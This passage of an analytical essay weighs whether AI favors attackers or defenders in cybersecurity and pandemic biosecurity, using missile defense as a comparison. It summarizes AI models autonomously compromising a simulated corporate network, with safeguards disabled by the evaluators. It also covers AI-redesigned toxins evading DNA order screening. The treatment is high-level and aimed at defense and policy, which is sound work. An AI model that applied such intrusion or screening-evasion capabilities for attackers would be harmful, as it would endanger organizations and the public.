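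A less ambitious approach is to reduce a program's attack surface, the parts that an outsider can reach. Outsiders have much less use for flaws in code they can't reach, including flaws that nobody has found. In October 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used Claude this way on 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works." *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the problems included protections that had been switched off unnoticed, and that the work led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely.

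These methods come closer than patching to meeting Nitze's condition of cost-effectiveness at the margin. After a single patch, an attacker can look for another flaw of the same kind. If programmers have removed every flaw of that kind, the attacker needs a different approach. One usually exists, such as deceiving an employee into giving up a password, so these methods make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

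### A hardened network for $168

Attackers usually need only one route through a company's network, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, showed that AI can find one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than those in the institute's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

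*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models received only an objective and worked out how to reach it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. No model had done this on AISI's earlier test networks.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company:

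- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

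The simulated company was also small and ran all its own computers, whereas most real organizations rely on cloud services. But a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model might have made the attacks more effective.

The absence of active defenders matters most. An intruder who works for 15 hours gives a security team 15 hours to notice something odd, and the test did not measure how often a team would notice. But many smaller organizations have nobody watching overnight, so a test without defenders is close to their real situation.

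AISI's test had no defenders, which made the attack look more effective. Missile defense tests have also been unrealistic, but mostly in ways that made the defense look better than it was. AISI also published its test conditions, and it can restore the missing protections, add defenders and rerun the test for a few hundred dollars.

The $168 figure does not show whether defense or offense is cheaper at the margin. To find out, AISI would have to close the route that a model had used, record what the repair cost, and measure how much more the next successful attack cost. Defenders would be in a strong position if a day's work raised the cost of an attack from $168 to $50,000, but not if it raised it only to $200. Any company with access to such a model could run this experiment on a copy of its own network. AISI did something similar on a small scale in a two-week exercise, in which its staff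 used several advanced models to look for mistakes in a test version of their research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

### Who gets the benefit

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine common arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considered how AI might change each. He found no single answer to which side has the advantage. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and can prepare to recover from an attack, but they have to keep everything running while they make changes and usually have more bureaucracy. Attackers choose the target and the time, and they need only one success.

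Most of the defenders' advantages cost money. A company's ability to watch its network helps only if it employs someone or buys a system to do the watching. The attacker can choose the target and the time no matter how much the company spends. AI could therefore help well-run organizations defend themselves while leaving others worse off.

Murphy and Stone make this argument about what they call trailing-edge organizations, which use old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

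This neglect has been partly rational. Because skilled attackers were scarce, many poorly defended companies were not worth their time. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes $20,000 worth of a hacker's labor and has a 10 percent chance of producing a $100,000 ransom. The expected return is only $10,000, so the hacker looks elsewhere. If AI lowers the cost to $200, the same attack becomes very profitable. To make it unprofitable again through security alone, the firm would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 10 percent to below 0.2 percent.

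The example leaves out the risk of arrest, which discourages some criminals. But it shows how a firm can become much less safe even if its own defenses don't change. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to invest more in security only after an attack has done serious damage. Companies also rarely pay for the harm a breach does to their customers, so they have less reason to prevent one.

A small business that uses an up-to-date version of Firefox gets the repairs Mozilla made with Mythos Preview without doing anything itself. But a hospital with software written for it 15 years ago may get nothing, because no supplier is working on that code. Most cyber defenses protect only those who install them, whereas a missile defense that covers a country protects everyone in it, whether or not they prepared.

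### HAWK and the value of open attack

Cryptographers have long tested new designs by inviting others to break them, and in July 2026 this practice exposed a serious weakness in HAWK before anyone relied on it. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is genuine and unaltered. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard.

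Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced on July 28 that its researchers, using Mythos Preview, had found a much better way to attack HAWK. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* says the work took 60 hours and about $100,000, and cut HAWK's key strength in half. Cryptographers measure strength as an exponent, so halving the strength of a key that took 2¹²⁸ steps to break would reduce that to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, according to The Hacker News (2026), and no working system depended on it.

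Missile defense has never had a test like the one the HAWK signature scheme went through. HAWK's design was public, attackers were free to try anything, and the designers could check the result themselves. Missile defense engineers choose the decoys for their own tests and have to keep much of the design secret. The designers of a good signature scheme can publish it and invite anyone to attack it, because it stays secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

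HAWK also shows the limits of open testing, since experts had reviewed the scheme for years without finding the weakness. The next AI model may break a design that has resisted every human attack. Withdrawing HAWK was painless only because it was not in use. If it had already protected banks and software updates, defenders would have had to replace it before attackers exploited the weakness.

Most software falls between HAWK and a missile defense. Its owners can attack a copy of it as often as they like, but the software changes constantly, and few organizations can stop using a product overnight.

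### Provoking attackers or equipping them

The arguments that defense provokes a buildup or makes war more likely are weak when applied to ordinary cyber defense, because no government's survival depends on being able to break into a hospital's network. Spies who lose one way into a network will look for another, but they would have needed new ones anyway as software changed.

There are exceptions. If faster patching threatens to close a way into a network that a government has saved for wartime, the government may be tempted to use it while it still works. A government might also be alarmed if a rival suddenly starts securing the networks that control its military forces, especially if this looks like preparation for an attack. But even if cyber conflict sometimes escalates, repairing ordinary software is unlikely to be the cause. Lohn cites a suggestion by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis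 that cyber operations can act as a "pressure release valve" by giving states an option short of war.

The more serious danger is that attackers can use the same tools. An interceptor in a silo cannot destroy a city, but a model that finds a software flaw for a maintainer can find the same flaw for a thief. The defensive work comes afterward, when people report the flaw, fix it and install the fix. Building a better model for finding flaws is therefore not defensive in itself, and a company that calls it defensive is assuming that it can control who uses the model and that defenders can act on the results.

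Anthropic acknowledged in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. As one precaution with the findings, its ledger at first shows each unpatched flaw only as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Readers can't recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can confirm that they match. A collection of thousands of unpatched flaws would still be valuable to thieves.

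### What a head start is worth

If attackers and defenders will eventually have the same tools, letting defenders use them first seems plainly better. Like Anthropic, OpenAI says that such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. How much a head start helps depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders repair in that time.

This lead may not last long. AISI compared the leading companies' models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers cannot withdraw access from a criminal. In 2025 the open models were six to ten months behind on cyber tasks. In the 2026 comparison they were about four months behind overall and about seven on a simulated network attack, according to The Decoder. They were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with a Claude model and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro,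 though the cheaper model was not necessarily as successful.

AISI cautions that these results do not predict how soon open models will match the large recent advance that began with Mythos Preview. If the gap were again seven months, criminals could have had a comparable model by early November 2026. By then, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

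That calculation understates what Glasswing achieved, because Anthropic's count leaves out many flaws that partners had repaired in products used by billions of people. But it suggests that extra help with repairs would be more valuable than longer exclusive access. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. It includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can, supports a group that helps maintainers deal with the reports, and offers some maintainers free use of its models. In October it also merged Glasswing with another program to create three levels of access for defenders. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still considered repair the bottleneck.

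Early access also goes to organizations that are already good at security. This makes sense when securing their software protects everyone who uses it, as with Firefox. But it does little for a water company that cannot shut down its pumps to install an update, and that company will face cheaper attacks whether or not it has early access.

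## Defenses against engineered pandemics

Unlike most cyber defenses, defenses against a contagious disease also protect people who don't use them, because someone who avoids infection can't pass it on. This could matter a great deal in an engineered pandemic, which starts when someone releases a pathogen they have built or altered.

Clean indoor air, masks and early detection work against many pathogens. Vaccines and drugs usually work against only one pathogen or a few related ones, so scientists often cannot finish developing them until they have identified the pathogen. Access controls, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, are meant to keep attackers from obtaining a pathogen.

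### Air, light and masks

People infected with a respiratory virus breathe out tiny droplets, some of which can float in a room for hours. Ventilation dilutes the droplets and filters trap them. Far-ultraviolet light, usually at a wavelength of 222 nanometers, damages the viruses inside the droplets. Dead skin cells and the film of tears over the eyes absorb most of this light, so lamps that emit it can stay on while people are in the room. The lamps produce a little ozone, so the room still needs some fresh air.

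Attackers would find it hard to design around these defenses. A decoy can fool a missile interceptor because the interceptor has to recognize its target, but a filter traps droplets by their size, whatever virus they carry. To avoid the filter, an attacker would have to choose a disease that spreads in some other way, such as through insects or food.

The evidence that ultraviolet devices reduce infectious virus in the air is stronger than the evidence that they prevent infections. In 2024, researchers at Columbia University reported that far-ultraviolet lamps cut infectious virus in the air of an occupied laboratory room by more than 99 percent. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested an older type of ultraviolet device in the shared spaces of Australian care homes. Respiratory infections fell by only about a tenth, and the main comparison could not rule out that the devices had no effect.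 Residents may have caught many of their infections elsewhere.

The evidence for masks is similar. In a Norwegian trial published in 2024, 8.9 percent of people asked to wear surgical masks in public reported symptoms of a respiratory infection over two weeks, compared with 12.2 percent of those asked not to, a reduction of about a quarter. However, the participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms.

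Masks can help within days if a country has stockpiled them. Fitting a country's buildings with clean-air equipment takes years, so it has to happen before an outbreak. AI has contributed little so far. OpenAI suggests that AI could speed up the development of better masks and clean-air technology, but someone would still have to pay for the equipment and install it.

### How partial protection can end an outbreak

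A simple example shows how imperfect measures can make a disease die out, as they do in the imaginary 2042 pandemic in *d/acc*. Suppose each case infects three other people, and 80 percent of infections happen indoors. On average, each case then causes 2.4 infections indoors and 0.6 elsewhere. Air cleaning that prevents 60 percent of the indoor infections cuts the 2.4 to 0.96, for a total of 1.56. If masks then prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections, the total falls to 0.94:

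3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) × 0.6 ≈ 0.94

Each group of cases is now slightly smaller than the one before, so the outbreak shrinks. The table shows what happens to an outbreak that starts with 100 cases, ignoring immunity and changes in behavior.

| Measures | People each case infects | New cases after ten rounds of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Masks only | 1.8 | 36,000 |
| Air cleaning only | 1.56 | 8,500 |
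| Both | 0.94 | 52 |

Together the two measures prevent 69 percent of infections. A missile defense that stopped 69 percent of 50 nuclear warheads would still let through 15 or 16, each able to destroy a city. Leaks matter less in an epidemic because one infection usually does limited harm by itself. Most of the damage comes from the chain of infections that follows, which even a leaky defense can stop.

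This also makes attacks harder. When each case infects three others, an attacker may need to infect only a few people, because the virus then spreads widely on its own. If each case infects only 0.94 others on average, each person the attacker infects leads to about 16 cases in total, counting the first. To cause a million cases, the attacker would have to infect more than 60,000 people directly.

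The margin is thin, however. If each case would infect 3.3 people without protection instead of three, then even with the same measures each case would infect more than one person, and the outbreak would grow. The assumed 60 percent is also far better than the result in the Australian care homes. If air cleaning prevented only 10 percent of indoor infections, each case would still infect about 1.7 people even with masks. That would not end the outbreak, but it would slow it and leave more time to make a vaccine.

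### Finding an outbreak early

Infected people shed viruses into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for known pathogens or for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. In January 2025, researchers found measles virus in Houston wastewater collected more than a week before officials confirmed the city's first cases of the year. A new engineered virus would be harder to recognize than measles because laboratories might not know what to look for.

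If each case infects three others and a round of infection takes five days, a warning ten days earlier lets officials respond when there are one-ninth as many new cases. A monitoring network can give such warnings as soon as it is running, but it takes time to build, and a warning prevents infections only if people act on it.

AI could pick out unusual patterns in large amounts of sequencing and hospital data, and help officials forecast where a disease will spread. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) describes a $3.9 million investment in projects that will turn data from an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo into forecasts.

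### Vaccines and drugs

The outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in Congo shows how long people may have to wait for a vaccine. Scientists had known about the virus, a relative of Ebola virus, since 2007. By September 13, 2026, officials had reported more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, and CEPI noted that there was still no licensed vaccine. This is partly because a vaccine for a rare disease in poor countries earns little money, which is an example of Nielsen's point that markets undersupply safety.

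Even a well-funded vaccine effort takes time. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December. CEPI wants to cut the time from genome to vaccine to 100 days, which is still 20 rounds of infection if each takes five days. If each case infected three others, a single case could in theory lead to 3.5 billion new cases in the twentieth round. If each infected 1.56 others, that round would have about 7,300. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay home, but the comparison shows how much a vaccine program can depend on air cleaning and masks to slow the spread until a vaccine is ready.

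One way around the delay is to make a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses and give it to people before an attack. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used AI to look for a weakness that coronaviruses share. Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* describes the result as the first vaccine designed entirely by AI to be tested in people. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) reports that the vaccine appeared safe in healthy volunteers and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses. The phase I trial mainly tested safety, so it did not show that the vaccine prevents disease. An attacker could also avoid the vaccine by using a virus from another family.

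AI can also help design drugs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described small proteins that the company's models had designed to attach to particular targets, as many drugs do. Of 322 designs tested in a laboratory, 35 attached to their targets, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That success rate of 10.9 percent is lower than the 19 percent that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialized design tool, originally reported. The GPT-6 models also relied on a specialized model to supply the proteins' sequences and choose which designs to test.

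In a second experiment, GPT-6 redesigned 272 fragments of antibody drugs, and 66 percent still attached to their targets. These are useful early steps, but a protein that attaches to its target may still fail as a drug. Researchers have to show that it is safe and effective in people, and then manufacturers have to make enough of it.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies sell synthetic DNA by mail, and a skilled laboratory can assemble a virus from it. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, put the cost of synthesizing a pathogen at less than $100,000. They cite a Canadian team that rebuilt an extinct relative of smallpox from mail-order DNA. Many suppliers therefore compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening can help as soon as a supplier adopts it.

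AI can help attackers get a dangerous DNA order past screening software. In a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins, changing their sequences in ways that might preserve their function. Screening software missed many of the redesigned proteins. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers used computers to predict which designs would work and did not produce the proteins.

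Hiding a harmful protein behind an unfamiliar sequence is similar to hiding a warhead inside a balloon, but defenders can do more about it because they can generate thousands of disguised sequences and test their screening software on them before an attacker tries one. AI can also help screeners judge what a sequence would do, not only what it resembles. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company OpenAI supports, is building this kind of screening.

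Gaps in coverage may be a bigger problem. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 goals that include having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90 percent of suppliers would catch a dangerous order, and an attacker tried ten suppliers at random, the chance that at least one would miss it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But the roughly nine orders that suppliers caught could lead the police to the attacker. Monrad and colleagues also want policies that make it hard to find out which suppliers are lax, because an attacker who knew would need only one order.

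### What Rosalind Biodefense has delivered

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program, which offers free access to GPT-Rosalind, covers many of these defenses. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists outbreak models, disease monitoring, medical countermeasures, and measures that don't rely on drugs. The company also helps selected developers launch their products. Among its government and research partners, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether the model can help scientists choose promising countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes. OpenAI also gave CEPI access for its 100-day vaccine effort, including work on the Ebola outbreak then under way.

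The published measurements of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 cover the model's abilities, not whether it has improved protection against disease, such as by helping anyone detect an outbreak sooner or finish a vaccine faster. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.2 percent on a test of predicting how changes to a laboratory procedure would affect the result, compared with 55.8 percent for the general model it was built from. In another test, designing DNA to attach to certain proteins, it did significantly worse than a simple, freely available method.

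OpenAI accepts that its work should be judged by results such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures, and in June 2026 it promised to measure real-world effects. The program is new, and these results take time. Bundibugyo still had no licensed vaccine more than 100 days after OpenAI announced CEPI's access, but that is weak evidence about the model, because much of vaccine development is trials and manufacturing.

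The program also carries a risk. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer advanced biology questions that its general models may refuse, although the model should still refuse to help make a weapon. The company does not automatically block unsafe answers in real time and relies mainly on vetting its customers. That may be reasonable for a few laboratories, but vetting becomes harder as access grows. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organizations worldwide in September 2026, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

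### Suspicion between states

Air filters pose no threat to other countries, but governments have often had reason to suspect one another's biological research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows countries to keep dangerous organisms for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." The convention has no inspectors to check whether countries keep them only for those purposes.

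The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines while its scientists developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

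The Soviet biological weapons program is poor evidence that defenses provoke buildups. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and had no large defenses against such weapons for Moscow to overcome. But Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders shared his belief, they may have been responding to an American program that did not exist. Inspections might have reassured them but would also have exposed the Soviet program.

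American biodefense work later raised suspicions too. In September 2001, the New York Times disclosed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, and made harmless bacteria there, to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically modified Russian strain of anthrax to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

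American officials said all three projects were defensive, and each could have taught them something useful about a real threat. But another government doing the same work in secret would have alarmed Washington. The disclosure came less than two months after the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention, partly because it feared that inspectors would learn too much about its biodefense work. The projects damaged trust, but there is no public evidence that they led another country to start a weapons program.

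Harmless work can also attract accusations. In 2022, Russia claimed that American-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were part of a weapons program. The United Nations said it knew of no such program. As with missile defense, such claims may reflect real fear or serve as an excuse.

### Could protection make a state readier to attack?

A contagious pathogen is a risky weapon because it can spread back to the country that released it. A state whose own population was protected would have less to fear from using one, which is the same worry that missile shields raise. In the earlier example, if the attacking country had clean air and masks and its rival had neither, the virus would die out in the attacking country, where each case would cause 0.94 new infections, but spread rapidly in the rival, where each case would cause three.

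The example depends on one country having protection that the other lacks. Countries can buy the same filters and masks, and neither loses anything if the other installs them. Clean air in both countries makes a pathogen a worse weapon for both, whereas a country can still gain by striking first when both have equally imperfect missile defenses. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so a country that uses it already has little reason to fear an epidemic at home, and clean air would do little to make it more tempting.

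A secret vaccine would be more worrying, because a state that had designed a new pathogen could vaccinate its soldiers or officials against it while everyone else remained vulnerable. Outsiders might see the vaccination campaign as a sign of a coming attack, or misread an ordinary campaign the same way. Publishing vaccine designs and sharing doses would reduce both dangers.

Whether a defense requires creating a dangerous organism also matters. Engineers can test filters and lamps with harmless microbes, and wastewater laboratories study pathogens already in the sewage. Vaccine developers may need to work with a dangerous pathogen, but often one that already exists. The riskiest defensive research makes a pathogen more contagious or resistant to treatment to prepare for such a threat. This could help in designing a vaccine, but the new organism might escape, someone might copy it, and a rival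 might reasonably suspect that it was a weapon. OpenAI excludes such dangerous research from the approved uses of its biodefense program.

Some strategists want biodefense to deter attacks as well as limit the damage. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, note that abilities once limited to state programs are becoming available to other groups. An attacker who expects an outbreak to die out quickly may not start one, though a group that only wants to kill people might try anyway. *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, calls for combining biodefense with "strategic signaling." Advertising stockpiles of masks would be safer than advertising secret research on new pathogens, because a rival can see that masks are not weapons.

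### Why biology may still favor the attacker

A virus copies itself at no expense to the attacker, but a defender has to pay for every filter and dose of vaccine. The attacker also chooses the pathogen, the place and the time. Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI makes this worse, because software that helps attackers can improve much faster than anyone can build physical defenses.

AI's abilities in biology have grown quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that AI could not yet design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch, as War on the Rocks reported. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reports that scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses by September 2026. A new virus is not necessarily dangerous to people, but the technical obstacle to designing a pathogen is smaller than it was.

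Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, found in April that an early version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI had switched off the model's biological content filters for the evaluation, and the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

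Attackers still face difficulties that these tests do not measure. They have to grow the pathogen, keep it stable and release it without being caught or infecting themselves. Testing it is also hard, because the only sure way to learn whether a new virus spreads well among people is to let it spread. But an attacker can accept many failures if one success is enough, and someone who copies a known pathogen already has evidence that it works.

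Whether defenders can overcome the attacker's advantage depends largely on what they have in place before an outbreak. Air filters protect people only once they are installed, and a factory that starts making masks after the first cases may be weeks too late. Scharfman and Strahle think the problem is solvable, but they write that the teams needed to research, prioritize and deploy the defenses do not yet exist.
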